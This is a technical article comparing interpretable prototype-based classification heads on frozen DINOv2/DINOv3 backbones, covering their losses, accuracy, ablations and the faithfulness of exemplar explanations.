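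**Clustering.** This term makes the image prototypes fit the patches:

L_cluster = −(1/N) Σ_i log Σ_j k(z_i, p_j; τ₁)

where N is the number of patches. It is low when every patch lies close to at least one image prototype. For the wing patch in the example, the inner sum is e⁸ + e⁵, apart from the constant. Raising the larger cosine from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the patch's loss by 0.97, while raising the smaller one from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers it by only 0.08. Each patch thus mainly attracts the image prototype that is already nearest. The term uses no class labels.

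**Classification.** The second term, a binary cross-entropy, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

L_discrim = −Σ_k [ y_k log s_k + (1 − y_k) log(1 − s_k) ]

Here y_k is 1 for the image's own class and for background, and 0 for all other classes. Because s_k is a maximum over patches, the loss for a correct class is low if at least one patch has a high probability of that class, while the loss for a wrong class is low only if every patch has a low probability of it.

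If the photograph in the example shows species A, the score of 0.88 for A adds 0.13 to the loss. If another patch had a weight of 0.953 for p₂ instead of p₁, it would give species B a probability of 0.95, which would add 3.0. Training would reduce this penalty by moving p₂ away from B's prototype, or the prototype away from p₂, until such patches counted as background or as A.

**Classes of the image prototypes.** A patch's class probability is a weighted average of the image prototypes' probabilities, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. In the example, the patch's probability of 0.88 is below the highest prototype's 0.924. If no image prototype matches the right class, no patch can match it. A third term therefore applies the same binary cross-entropy directly to the image prototypes, taking the maximum over all five.

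**Diversity.** The fourth term discourages duplicates. For each class prototype c_i, it adds

−log [ exp(1/τ_c) / Σ_j exp( cos(c_i, c_j) / τ_c ) ]

with τ_c = 0.02. A closely related expression applies to the five image prototypes. If a set had only two members, exact duplicates would cost 0.69 each, but a cosine of 0.9 would cost only 0.007. The term separates near-copies, but two image prototypes could still divide one wing between them at almost no cost.

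**Consistency.** The last term uses two copies of each training image with the same crop and flip but different colours and blur. Patch i covers the same region in both copies, so it should belong to the same group:

L_CARL = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j w*_ij log w_ij

The weights w_ij come from one copy and w*_ij from the other. A patch with weights of 0.953 and 0.047 in both copies contributes 0.19. It contributes 0.69 if the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 in both, and 2.9 if they are 0.953 and 0.047 in one copy but reversed in the other. Minimizing the term therefore favors assignments that are confident and consistent between the copies.

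The two copies come from the same photograph, and none of the five terms compares the wing in one photograph with the wing in another. Whether parts are consistent across images therefore depends on the backbone's embeddings and on the shared queries and decoder.

### Accuracy compared with a linear probe

Mannix and colleagues used almost the same training settings on every dataset. They made 50 passes through the training images in batches of 64, except on ImageNet, where they made 20 passes in batches of 1,024. They compared ComFe with the linear probes that Oquab and colleagues published for the same frozen DINOv2 models. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

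| Dataset | ViT-S, linear probe | ViT-S, ComFe | ViT-L, linear probe | ViT-L, ComFe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 81.1 | 83.0 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 81.6 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 93.6 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 74.0 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 83.9 |
| Food-101 | 89.1 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| CUB | 88.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 89.2 |
| Oxford Pets | 95.1 | 94.6 | 96.6 | 95.9 |
| Flowers-102 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

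With ViT-S, ComFe roughly halves the linear probe's error rate on cars but does slightly worse than the probe on birds, pets and flowers. With ViT-L, the deficit on birds grows to 1.3 points. The results show that a classifier head can be interpretable without losing much accuracy, at least on datasets like these.

ComFe's results do not establish that prototypes improve accuracy, because a linear probe usually uses only the class token, while ComFe processes all the patches through a decoder. For ViT-S, that decoder has 8 million parameters, more than a third as many as the backbone. Earlier work cited by Mannix and colleagues found that using the patch embeddings as well as the class token can improve accuracy and robustness.

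A fairer baseline would be an attentive probe, a non-interpretable head that learns how much weight to give each patch before classifying the image. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many such heads on frozen backbones, including DINOv2, and treats the linear probe on the class token as a separate baseline. If an attentive probe of similar size matched ComFe's 91.1% on cars, the gain would come from access to the patches. If it fell well short, grouping and prototypes would account for some of the gain.

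Mannix and colleagues also tested the models trained on ImageNet on four other image sets. ImageNet-V2 contains new and somewhat harder photographs of the same classes. Sketch contains drawings, ImageNet-R art, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-A natural photographs that older networks often misclassify.

| Test set | ViT-S, linear probe | ViT-S, ComFe without background | ViT-S, ComFe | ViT-L, linear probe | ViT-L, ComFe |
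| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Sketch | 41.2 | 44.4 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 59.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.1 | 57.9 | 58.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 18.9 | 24.0 | 26.4 | 52.0 | 55.0 |

ComFe did better on all four, by up to 7.5 points with ViT-S and up to 3 points with ViT-L. Most of the gain remains when the head has no background class, so it probably doesn't come mainly from ignoring misleading backgrounds. On ImageNet-A, ComFe without background prototypes still beats the linear probe by 5.1 points. Access to the patches could account for much of this gain too.

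### Comparison with older interpretable models

ComFe with ViT-S was also more accurate than the older interpretable models that Mannix and colleagues list. On CUB it reached 87.6%, compared with 85.5% for ProtoPool, 84.9% for ProtoPFormer, 84.3% for PIP-Net and 79.2% for ProtoPNet. On Stanford Cars it reached 91.1%, almost the same as ProtoPFormer's 91.0%.

The older models used weaker backbones, such as ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. A linear probe on DINOv2's ViT-S reaches 88.1% on CUB, higher than ComFe and all of these models, so the backbone alone could explain ComFe's lead over them on CUB. That explanation doesn't fit Cars, where the linear probe reaches only 81.6% and ComFe closes the gap to ProtoPFormer with the same backbone.

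Mannix and colleagues accept that the older models might benefit from DINOv2's weights, but they point out that those models had the advantages of finetuned backbones and settings tuned for each dataset. Some would also need considerable redesign to work with a frozen transformer. PIP-Net, for instance, uses the backbone's own outputs as prototype scores, so it would need a new head to produce these scores.

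ComFe is also cheaper to train. Mannix and colleagues measured training on CUB with one NVIDIA A100 graphics card and batches of 64 images:

| Model | Backbone | Time per pass | Passes | Total time | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPFormer | ViT-L, 300 million parameters | 42 s | 200 | 140 min | 28 GB |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-tiny, 29 million parameters | 121 s | 60 | 121 min | 42 GB |
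| ComFe | ViT-L, 300 million parameters, frozen | 34 s | 50 | 28 min | 5 GB |

The total times are the product of the two columns before them. ComFe takes only slightly less time per pass than ProtoPFormer, because every image still has to go through the large backbone. Its total time is lower mostly because it needs fewer passes. Its memory use is probably low because the backbone is frozen, so training doesn't require storing the intermediate results of all the backbone's layers to compute updates. At 5 GB, the head would fit on many consumer graphics cards.

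### Ablations and the limits of accuracy

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. Mannix and colleagues trained each variant of ComFe five times with the ViT-S backbone and reported the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy.

| Variant | Aircraft | Pets | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five losses | 76.8 ± 0.7 | 94.8 ± 0.4 | 91.0 ± 0.2 |
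| Without the loss on image prototype classes | 76.4 ± 2.2 | 94.7 ± 0.6 | 90.5 ± 0.7 |
| Without diversity | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 90.8 ± 0.3 |
| Without consistency | 76.8 ± 1.0 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 90.9 ± 0.5 |

No removal lowered the mean by more than half a point. The loss on image prototype classes may make training more stable, since the results on aircraft and cars varied about three times as much without it. None of the ablations removed the clustering loss or the main classification loss.

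The number of prototypes also had little effect. Using one class prototype per class instead of three changed accuracy from 77.6% to 76.7% on aircraft and left it at 91.0% on cars. Using ten image prototypes instead of five gave 76.1% on aircraft and 91.3% on cars. Label smoothing made no clear difference either.

This insensitivity is convenient for classifying images, because the default settings will usually do, but it also means that accuracy doesn't show whether the parts are any good. A head with ten image prototypes may divide a bird into quite different regions from a head with five. A head trained without the consistency loss may assign the same patch to different groups before and after a change of colour. These heads would be almost equally accurate, so a developer who used accuracy to choose between them would be picking the explanation almost at random.

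These ablations report only accuracy, so they don't show what happened to the parts. The parts may have hardly changed, in which case the diversity and consistency losses are unnecessary, or they may have become worse without reducing the classifier's accuracy. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require a measure of the parts themselves, such as how often an image prototype covers the same annotated part.

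The temperature experiments raise a similar problem for the displayed confidence. The table applies three values of τ₂ to the cosines of 0.60 and 0.55 from the example and adds the accuracies that Mannix and colleagues measured at each temperature:

| τ₂ | Probability from cosines 0.60 and 0.55 | Aircraft | Pets | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 76.5 | 95.0 | 90.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.924 | 77.0 | 94.9 | 91.0 |
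| 0.05 | 0.731 | 77.8 | 94.9 | 91.1 |

The temperature setting barely affects accuracy, but it can make the same pair of cosines appear as near certainty or as a moderate preference. The difference may be smaller in practice, since a head trained at a higher temperature can learn to place its prototypes further apart. Still, the similarities displayed by ComFe models trained at different temperatures are not comparable.

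### The opacity of the decoder

ComFe replaces a linear layer with an uninterpretable decoder of 8 million parameters. For ViT-L, the head has 57 million parameters. The formulas that follow the decoder are transparent, but they take as input five vectors that can't be interpreted.

In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) do not use the class token in their classifier because the backbone computes it by opaquely mixing information from the whole image, which could introduce features that have no location. ComFe also avoids the class token, but its decoder mixes information from all the patches before it outputs an image prototype, so a similar objection could apply.

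One defence of ComFe is that the decoder affects the prediction only through five vectors in the same space as the patch embeddings, so anyone can compare them with the patches. If an image prototype is supposed to represent the wing, its cosine similarity should be high with the wing patches and lower with the others. The clustering loss trains the decoder to produce vectors that pass this check. If they do pass, how the decoder found them would matter no more than how k-means was initialised.

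This defence is sound for the grouping of patches. It is weaker for the class, because the classification loss also trains the decoder, and a very small shift of an image prototype can change the prediction. Suppose the class prototypes of A and B in the example are perpendicular. Moving p₁ just far enough to swap its cosines to them, from 0.60 and 0.55 to 0.55 and 0.60, reduces the probability of A from 0.924 to 0.076. Yet the new p₁ has a cosine of 0.9975 to the old one, and its cosine to any patch changes by at most 0.07, so the wing patches would stay in the same group and the map of the five regions would look almost the same.

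A decoder could therefore recognise the species from the bird's head and add a slight shift to the image prototype that represents the wing. The explanation would then show the wing as the evidence, with a convincing map and a high similarity. Nothing in the published results indicates that ComFe's decoder does this, but the check on the grouping would not reveal it. Using one decoder layer instead of two lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 75.3% on aircraft and from 91.1% to 90.3% on cars, but this may be because the second layer finds better groups or because it does some of the classifying itself.

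A stricter check would replace each image prototype with the weighted average of its patches, scaled to length one, and measure accuracy again. If accuracy stayed about the same, the decoder would add little beyond the grouping. Another check would train the decoder with only the clustering and consistency losses and let the classification loss update only the class prototypes. Mannix and colleagues include neither variant in their ablations.

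Other designs have no such decoder. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning (2025)* divides the embeddings into clusters and updates each prototype with the average of its cluster, so a prototype cannot drift away from the patches it represents. Zimmermann and colleagues apply a small network to each patch embedding separately and then average the results over the image, so the network cannot move information from a bird's head to its wing. Neither design prevents context leakage, because the frozen backbone has already mixed information between the patches.

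## Heads that learn prototypes together with the classifier

ComFe classifies an image through five group centres, which its decoder computes by mixing information from all the patches. Four other heads have no such decoder and score every patch directly. They differ mainly in whether they score the backbone's own embeddings or first pass those embeddings through a trained network that can change which patches count as similar.

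### ProtoFM's route from patch to class

ProtoFM takes the 256 patch embeddings of a frozen DINOv2 ViT-B with registers. A small trained network, the projector, maps each embedding F_i to a vector Z_i. The model computes the cosine similarity between Z_i and each of 300 prototypes, which all classes share. A prototype for a red crown can therefore count towards several species of woodpecker.

The presence of prototype p_n in the image is the average of its k highest cosines:

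h_n = mean of the k highest values of cos(Z_i, p_n) over all patches i

A linear layer with no negative weights turns these values into a score for each class d:

y_d = Σ_n W_dn h_n

Suppose k is 3 and the crown prototype has cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with its three best patches. Its presence is their average, 0.8, and with a weight of 5 it adds 4.0 to the score for red-bellied woodpecker. A barred-wing prototype with a presence of 0.6 and a weight of 3 adds 1.8, for a total of 5.8. Averaging over several patches makes the score depend less on a single odd patch than taking the maximum, as ProtoPNet does. The non-negative weights keep the explanation simple, because a prototype that is present can only add to a species' score.

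Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2024) used a more complicated rule in *ProtoS-ViT*, an earlier version of the model. They applied a softmax across the prototypes at each patch, so a higher score for one prototype lowered the others. Each prototype's map of the image then went through two filters of its own, one covering a single patch and the other a 3 by 3 block, and the model took the maximum of the normalised sum of their outputs. The larger filter lets the score depend on whether matching patches are next to each other, which a plain maximum ignores. The two versions are about equally accurate. ProtoS-ViT reached 85.2% on CUB and 93.5% on Stanford Cars, compared with ProtoFM's 86.3% and 92.4%.

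### Training the projector and the prototypes

ProtoFM trains on two versions of each photograph that differ in crop and colour. It keeps a set of student prototypes, which gradient descent updates, and a set of teacher prototypes, which are a running average of the student prototypes. When the model compares patches with prototypes, the student's side of the calculation trains only the prototypes, and the teacher's side trains only the projector.

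The classification loss is ordinary cross-entropy, applied to the predictions from both sides. Class labels therefore influence the projector as well as the prototypes, so they help determine which patches end up close together. Four other losses constrain what the projector and prototypes can learn.

The assignment loss asks that a region of the photograph match the same prototype in both versions. A softmax over the cosines gives each patch i a set of weights A_in that add up to one over the prototypes. After lining up the regions that the two crops share, the loss is

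L_assign = −(1/N) Σ_i log Σ_n A^s_in A^t_in

where s and t mark the student's and the teacher's weights and N is the number of patches. Like ComFe's consistency loss, it favours assignments that are confident and agree between the two versions, but ComFe's versions differ only in colour and blur.

Assigning every patch in every photograph to one prototype would bring this loss to zero. The alignment loss prevents that by tying the assignments to the frozen backbone. For patches i and j, let F_ij be the cosine between their original embeddings and A_ij the cosine between their assignment weights. The loss is the average over pairs of

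−(F_ij − b) A_ij

(Turbé and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which would make training push similar patches apart.) The shift b changes during training. If b is 0.4, the gull's wing and the aircraft's wing from the earlier example, with a cosine of 0.93, lower the loss by 0.53 when they share a prototype. The gull's wing and the wheel, with a cosine of 0, raise it by 0.4 when they share one. The loss therefore penalizes assigning every patch to the same prototype. It also compares patches from different photographs in a batch, which none of ComFe's losses does.

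The contrastive loss compares whole parts. For each prototype, the model averages the projected patches in each version of the photograph, weighting each patch by its assignment to that prototype. The loss is low when the crown average from one version resembles the crown average from the other version more than it resembles the wing average. The loss includes only prototypes that are the best match for at least one patch.

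The sparsity loss reduces the number of prototypes behind a prediction. It acts on R, the table of contributions W_dn h_n:

L_sparse = α ‖R‖₁² / ‖R‖₂² + γ ‖R‖₂

Here ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the contributions and ‖R‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Contributions of 3, 0 and 0 give a ratio of 9/9 = 1, while 1, 1 and 1 give 9/3 = 3. The ratio therefore acts as a count of the prototypes in use. The last term keeps the contributions from growing without limit.

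Unlike ComFe, ProtoFM weights its losses, with 5 for alignment, 2 each for assignment and classification, 1 for the contrastive loss and 0.1 for sparsity. Turbé and colleagues used these weights for all their general datasets. For chest X-rays, they changed only the classification weight, raising it to 5.

### ProtoFM's accuracy and its baseline

After training, 74 of the 300 prototypes remained in use on CUB and 76 on Stanford Cars. An average prediction drew on six or seven of them. Turbé and colleagues took their linear-probe figures from the original DINOv2 paper, but Zimmermann and colleagues trained their own probe on the class token of the same backbone and got different results:

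| Dataset | ProtoFM | Linear probe, DINOv2 paper | Linear probe, Zimmermann and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB | 86.3 | 89.6 | 87.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 92.4 | 88.2 | 91.7 |

ProtoFM is 3.3 points worse than the published probe on birds and 4.2 points better on cars. Compared with the newer probe from Zimmermann and colleagues, it is 1.6 points worse on birds and 0.7 points better on cars. They attribute their probe's lower score on birds to the original evaluation, which could combine several layers and add averaged patch embeddings. That doesn't explain why their probe scores higher than the published one on cars. The published probes for cars may be weak, in which case ComFe's large lead over them is also partly due to that weakness.

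Changing the backbone can shift accuracy by more than these gaps. With a CLIP model, which learns from images paired with text, ProtoFM's accuracy rose to 93.6% on cars but fell to 77.4% on birds.

Turbé and colleagues also tried RAD-DINO, a vision transformer pretrained on chest X-rays, as the backbone. ProtoFM reached an AUROC of 86.1% for detecting pneumonia in the RSNA dataset, compared with 88.4% for a linear probe on the same backbone.

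### Clustering the patches of each class

ProtoFM learns its prototypes by gradient descent, while *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, by Zhu, Fan and colleagues, computes prototypes by averaging. Each class has its own prototypes, usually five, for a total of 1,000 across the 200 species in CUB.

The first stage uses frozen DINOv2 embeddings and makes a single pass through the training images. For every batch, it goes through these steps:

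1. Discard background patches by thresholding the first principal component of the embeddings.
2. Collect the remaining patches from all images of one class, and compute their cosine similarity to that class's five prototypes.
3. Assign each patch to one prototype so that the total similarity is as high as possible, with the condition that every prototype receives about the same number of patches.
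4. Move each prototype slightly towards the average of its patches: new prototype = 0.99 × old prototype + 0.01 × average.

The condition in step 3 keeps all the patches from going to one prototype. Suppose a class has two prototypes and four patches, whose cosine similarities to the prototypes are 0.8 and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.5 and 0.6. Without the condition, the first three patches would go to the first prototype. Equal shares require moving one of them to the second, and moving the third patch reduces the total similarity least, by 0.1. Real batches are much larger, so the method uses the Sinkhorn algorithm. It computes exp(similarity / 0.05) for every patch and prototype pair, then alternately rescales the rows and columns of the table until both have the required totals.

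Dividing the patches equally among prototypes suits some parts better than others. A bird's wing may cover dozens of patches and its eye less than one. If five prototypes each cover about a fifth of the bird, the eye is unlikely to get its own prototype.

To classify an image, the head finds the highest cosine similarity between each prototype and any patch, then takes a weighted sum of the five values for each class, using learned weights. This gave 78.0% accuracy on CUB after the first stage. Without the assignment constraints, accuracy was 9.3%.

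In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues add one new transformer block, with about 7 million parameters in a ViT-B, after the existing ones. It starts as a copy of the last block, with some weights set to zero so that it initially passes its input through unchanged. Training then adjusts only this block and the class weights for five passes, while the prototypes and all the original backbone weights stay fixed. The backbone is therefore still frozen, but the new block changes its embeddings before they reach the prototypes.

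The second stage raised accuracy from 78.0% to 91.0%. Its loss combines the classification error with a term that pulls each patch towards its assigned prototype and away from the other prototypes of the same class.

### Older heads on the same backbone

Zhu and colleagues also retrained several older heads on DINOv2. TesNet, a successor to ProtoPNet, keeps each class's prototypes perpendicular to one another. EvalProtoPNet extends TesNet with additions meant to make the prototypes more consistent. The figures are accuracies with five prototypes per class.

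| Head | CUB, ViT-B | Cars, ViT-B | Dogs, ViT-B | CUB, ViT-S | Cars, ViT-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 88.16 | 86.75 | 84.90 | 85.52 | 79.51 |
| TesNet | 90.35 | 87.15 | 87.44 | 88.95 | 82.55 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 90.06 | 91.46 | 88.08 | 88.19 | 87.09 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 90.82 | 93.63 | 88.59 | 88.16 | 86.10 |

The older heads used three added trainable blocks instead of one because they performed best that way. With ViT-B, the new method leads on all three datasets, by 6.9 points over ProtoPNet on cars but by only half a point over TesNet on birds. With ViT-S, it comes second on cars and third on birds.

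The comparison also changes how ProtoFM and ComFe rank against older interpretable models on birds. With DINOv2 and the added blocks, ProtoPNet scores almost 2 points higher than ProtoFM on CUB, though it uses far more prototypes. Turbé and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 79.2%, 7 points below ProtoFM, but that figure comes from an older convolutional backbone. TesNet with ViT-S beats ComFe's 87.6% on birds, so ComFe no longer leads the older models. On cars, ComFe's 91.1% is still 4 points above the best ViT-S result in the table.

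ProtoPNet's prototypes clustered in one place even though its accuracy was high. Zhu and colleagues drew a box around the best match for each of the correct species' five prototypes and measured how much the boxes overlapped. With ViT-B, the average overlap was 88% for ProtoPNet and less than 6% for their own method. A ProtoPNet user would often have seen five matches to the same part of the bird.

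### Assigning a few shared features to each class

With 200 classes, even five prototypes per class add up to 1,000, and a reader can't easily see how two classes differ. *QPM* (2025), by Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, describes every class by five features from a small shared set. Zimmermann and colleagues later adapted this method to frozen DINOv2 as DINO-QPM.

A four-layer network converts each patch embedding separately into 512 feature values. The model averages each feature over the 256 patches, and an ordinary linear layer at first turns the 512 averages into class scores. After 40 passes of training, an optimisation step selects which features to keep and which classes use them.

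*CHiQPM* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, sets out the conditions. Let s_d be 1 if the model keeps feature d and 0 otherwise, and let w_cd be 1 if class c uses feature d and 0 otherwise. DINO-QPM requires

Σ_d s_d = 50

Σ_d w_cd s_d = 5 for every class c

Among the solutions that meet these conditions, the solver looks for one in which features correlate strongly with the classes that use them, the selected features differ from each other, and each feature responds in a small area of the image. The problem is a quadratic program because its objective contains products of two unknowns. For instance, the penalty for two similar features applies only if the model keeps both.

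The network then trains for another 50 passes with the assignments fixed. A class score is now the unweighted sum of the averages of its five features.

This makes the difference between two classes easy to read. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features, which cancel out when their scores are compared. If the feature found only in Brewer's blackbird, which responds to the beak, averages 0.30 and the feature found only in the rusty blackbird averages 0.10, then Brewer's blackbird scores 0.20 higher. Zimmermann and colleagues note that ornithologists also use the beak to tell these species apart.

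Averaging over the whole image favours large parts. A response of 1 in each of 50 wing patches adds as much to the average as a response of 50 in a single beak patch, so the network has to learn much stronger responses for small parts.

DINO-QPM reached 88.3% on CUB and 94.0% on Stanford Cars, slightly above the group's own linear probes. Forty features with four per class did equally well. Because the frozen embeddings can be stored in advance, each pass took about six seconds on a consumer graphics card, and all 90 took about nine minutes.

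On CUB, accuracy was 78.1% before the selection and ten points higher afterwards. The rise may not come from using fewer features, because the final 50 passes also add penalties on the size of the feature values. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the strength of one of these penalties, probably because it suppresses responses to the background.

DINO-QPM is more sensitive to the backbone than ComFe is. Its CUB accuracy fell to 83.3% with a ViT-B without registers, and was 83.4% with ViT-S and 86.5% with ViT-L. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that ViT-L's patch embeddings contain too little information about the whole image. Their evidence is that the cosine similarity between the average patch embedding and the class token is 0.02 for ViT-L, compared with 0.44 for ViT-B. If this is right, some of DINO-QPM's accuracy comes from context leakage.

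### Prototypes as sets of vectors

DINO-QPM has no prototypes in the usual sense, and its features come from a network with about 11 million parameters. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) compares prototypes directly with the backbone's embeddings, without such a network. The task is to tell male from female gazelles in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Males have long, ringed horns and heavy necks, while females have shorter, thinner horns.

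With 1,109 training images, they argue that a trained adapter would be likely to overfit. They use a frozen DINOv3 ViT-L, which gives 196 patches per image, and build the prototypes from the training images before any gradient descent:

1. Keep the 30% of patches that receive the most attention from the class token.
2. Group them within each image by k-means, drop groups of fewer than 4 patches, and trim groups of more than 12.
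3. Cluster the groups from all images by their averages into 96 clusters, and take the real group nearest each cluster centre as a prototype.

Each prototype is a set of 4 to 12 vectors, called members. One set might cover two horns and the forehead between them, a shape that a single vector or a square block of patches would represent badly.

Two members of such a set could both match the same clearly visible horn in a new image. To discourage this, the model makes them compete for patches. Suppose member A splits its weight 0.6 to 0.4 between patches 1 and 2, and member B splits its weight 0.9 to 0.1. The total weights on the patches are then 1.5 and 0.5. The model divides each weight by the total for its patch, then rescales so that each member's weights add up to one. A's weights become 0.33 and 0.67, and B's become 0.75 and 0.25, so A now mostly matches patch 2 while B still mostly matches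 patch 1.

A gazelle in profile may show only one horn, so a member can also opt out. A gate scales its contribution by

g = sigmoid( (highest cosine − α) / 0.1 )

where the threshold α starts at 0.2 and changes with training. At that threshold, a member whose best cosine is 0.5 keeps 95% of its weight, and one whose best cosine is 0.1 keeps 27%. The prototype's score is the average over all its members, including those that opt out. If three of four members score 0.6 and the fourth contributes almost nothing, the prototype scores about 0.45, so missing parts lower the score.

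The class score is a sum of prototype scores with non-negative weights, as in ProtoFM. Training adjusts the members, the thresholds and these weights. The members start as real patch embeddings, but training moves them away from those embeddings to fit the class labels.

Boneh Shitrit and colleagues report the macro-F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the two sexes. Their model scored 0.878, and a linear probe on the same backbone scored 0.891. Earlier work on this dataset reached at most 0.758, but with different backbones. Removing prototypes that matched habitat instead of animals and refitting the class weights lowered their model's score only to 0.874.

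With a single vector per prototype, the score fell to 0.838. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues conclude that sets of vectors are essential, but the difference in accuracy is only about nine images in a test set of 240. The restricted model also had fewer vectors in total, 96 compared with at least 384 in the full model. Testing a model with several hundred separate single-vector prototypes would show whether grouping vectors into sets helps.

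### Original space or learned projection

If a head compares patches in the backbone's original space, a prototype's matches depend only on the prototype and on similarities that existed before anyone chose the task. A learned projection can rearrange those similarities. The three-entry vectors from earlier show how far this can go. In the original space, the cosine between the aircraft's wing, (4, 0, 3), and the gull's wing, (2, 1, 2), was 0.93, and the cosine between the aircraft's wing and the wheel, (1, 2, −2), was −0.13. Take a projection that subtracts the third entry from the first and keeps the second:

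- aircraft's wing: (1, 0)
- gull's wing: (0, 1)
- wheel: (3, 2)

The cosine is now 0 between the two wings and 0.83 between the aircraft's wing and its wheel. This could help a classifier separate aircraft from birds, because the two aircraft parts now lie close together. But a prototype that began as a wing would also mark wheels, which a reader who saw a wing as its exemplar would have no reason to expect.

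Zimmermann and colleagues object to prototype models in general because nothing forces the models' measure of similarity to agree with human judgement. The objection also applies to similarity in the original embedding space, but that similarity comes from pretraining on millions of varied images and can be examined once for all tasks. A projection learned for each dataset changes the measure, so it must be examined again each time.

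The reason to add a projection is accuracy. DINOv2 places the heads of many birds close together, which helps with finding heads but is less useful for telling 200 species apart. The clearest evidence is that Zhu and colleagues gained thirteen points from their added block. DINO-QPM's accuracy with five features per class also rose sharply as its patch network became deeper.

Neither result proves that the original space is inadequate. The prototypes that scored 78.0% were plain averages that had not been trained to distinguish species. Linear probes reach about 88% on CUB from the unmodified class token, and ComFe reaches a similar accuracy with trained class prototypes in the original space, although its decoder contributes to that accuracy. The gazelle model shows that trained prototypes can come close to a linear probe without any projection, but it only had to separate two classes with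 visibly different horns. A direct test would train the same prototypes on CUB with and without a projector.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a projection has rearranged the patch embeddings. When Zhu and colleagues removed the loss that ties patches to their assigned prototypes, accuracy fell only from 91.0% to 90.8%, but the average overlap between the regions marked for a species rose from about 3% to 20%. ProtoFM's alignment loss has a similar purpose, and the prototypes became less consistent without it. A head with a learned projection therefore needs such a constraint, and its evaluation should measure the parts as well as accuracy.

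The accuracies below come from different training set-ups, so gaps of a point or two between heads mean little.

| | ProtoFM | Zhu and colleagues | DINO-QPM | Part-set prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen backbone | DINOv2 ViT-B | DINOv2 ViT-B | DINOv2 ViT-B | DINOv3 ViT-L |
| Space for comparing patches | learned projection | output of an added block | learned features | original |
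| Trained by gradient descent | projector, prototypes, class weights | added block, class weights | patch network | members, thresholds, class weights |
| Score of one part | mean of the k best patches | best patch | mean over all patches | mean over members |
| Parts in use | 74 on CUB, shared | 1,000 on CUB, 5 per class | 50 shared, 5 per class | 96 shared |
| Accuracy | CUB 86.3, Cars 92.4 | CUB 90.8, Cars 93.6 | CUB 88.3, Cars 94.0 | gazelles 87.9 |

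## How a prototype is shown through example images

The usual way to find an exemplar for a prototype is to search the training images for regions whose vectors resemble it, and to display the best match:

e(p) = the training region z with the highest cos(z, p)

Sorting the regions by the same cosine gives several exemplars instead of one.

ProtoPNet also replaces the prototype with the vector it finds, a step called projection. PIP-Net, ComFe and ProtoFM keep the prototype as trained and only display nearby training regions. A prototype that is the centre of a cluster, or an entry in a codebook (a fixed list of vectors to which a model assigns patches), can also be shown through a sample of the patches assigned to it.

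### What an exemplar at cosine 0.7 leaves out

Suppose a head has an unprojected prototype for a woodpecker's red crown, and the closest training region has a cosine of 0.7 to it. With both vectors scaled to length one, the exemplar is the sum of two perpendicular parts:

e = 0.7 p + 0.71 u

Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to p. The two parts are almost equally long, but only the first affects the exemplar's similarity to the prototype. The second might represent the bark behind the head, the lighting or the angle of the beak. A reader sees all of this together in the picture and can't tell which part affects the similarity.

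Now suppose a patch x in a new photograph also has a cosine of 0.7 to the prototype, so that x = 0.7 p + 0.71 v for some other perpendicular vector v. Its cosine to the exemplar is

cos(x, e) = 0.49 + 0.51 (u · v)

This is 1 if u and v are the same, about 0.49 if they are unrelated, and −0.02 if they are opposite. The explanation would show the two regions side by side as a match, even though they might share only a moderate resemblance to the prototype, which nobody can see. A closer match to the prototype narrows the range but doesn't remove the problem, since a patch with a cosine of 0.9 to the prototype could still have a cosine to the exemplar anywhere from 0.32 to 0.94.

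It therefore helps to print the exemplar's cosine similarity to the prototype. For ProtoFM, Turbé and colleagues show several of the patches nearest to a prototype, with the similarity above each. Several exemplars are also more informative than one, because what they share is more likely to be what the prototype represents.

The nearest regions still make a prototype look more uniform than it is. If a prototype is the average of its cluster, scaled to length one, and the members have an average cosine of 0.7 to it, then the average cosine between two random members is about 0.7² = 0.49. A random sample of members would show this variety, which the five members nearest the centre would hide. Turbé and colleagues used 50 randomly chosen images per prototype to check part consistency.

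### ComFe's exemplars and unused prototypes

For each class prototype, ComFe searches the image prototypes in the training set, rather than single patches, for the one with the highest cosine similarity. The exemplar is the part of the photograph assigned to that image prototype. It can show a whole wing, which is easier to recognise than a 14-pixel square of feathers. However, the image prototype is a vector produced by the decoder, so the exemplar shows the patches assigned to that vector rather than the vector itself.

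Mannix and colleagues displayed the exemplars for every class in their bird, car and aircraft datasets and found that ComFe did not use all of its class prototypes. For most bird species in CUB, it used only one of the three prototypes, and the other two had low cosine similarity to all the training data. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs and far more images per class, ComFe commonly used two prototypes per class.

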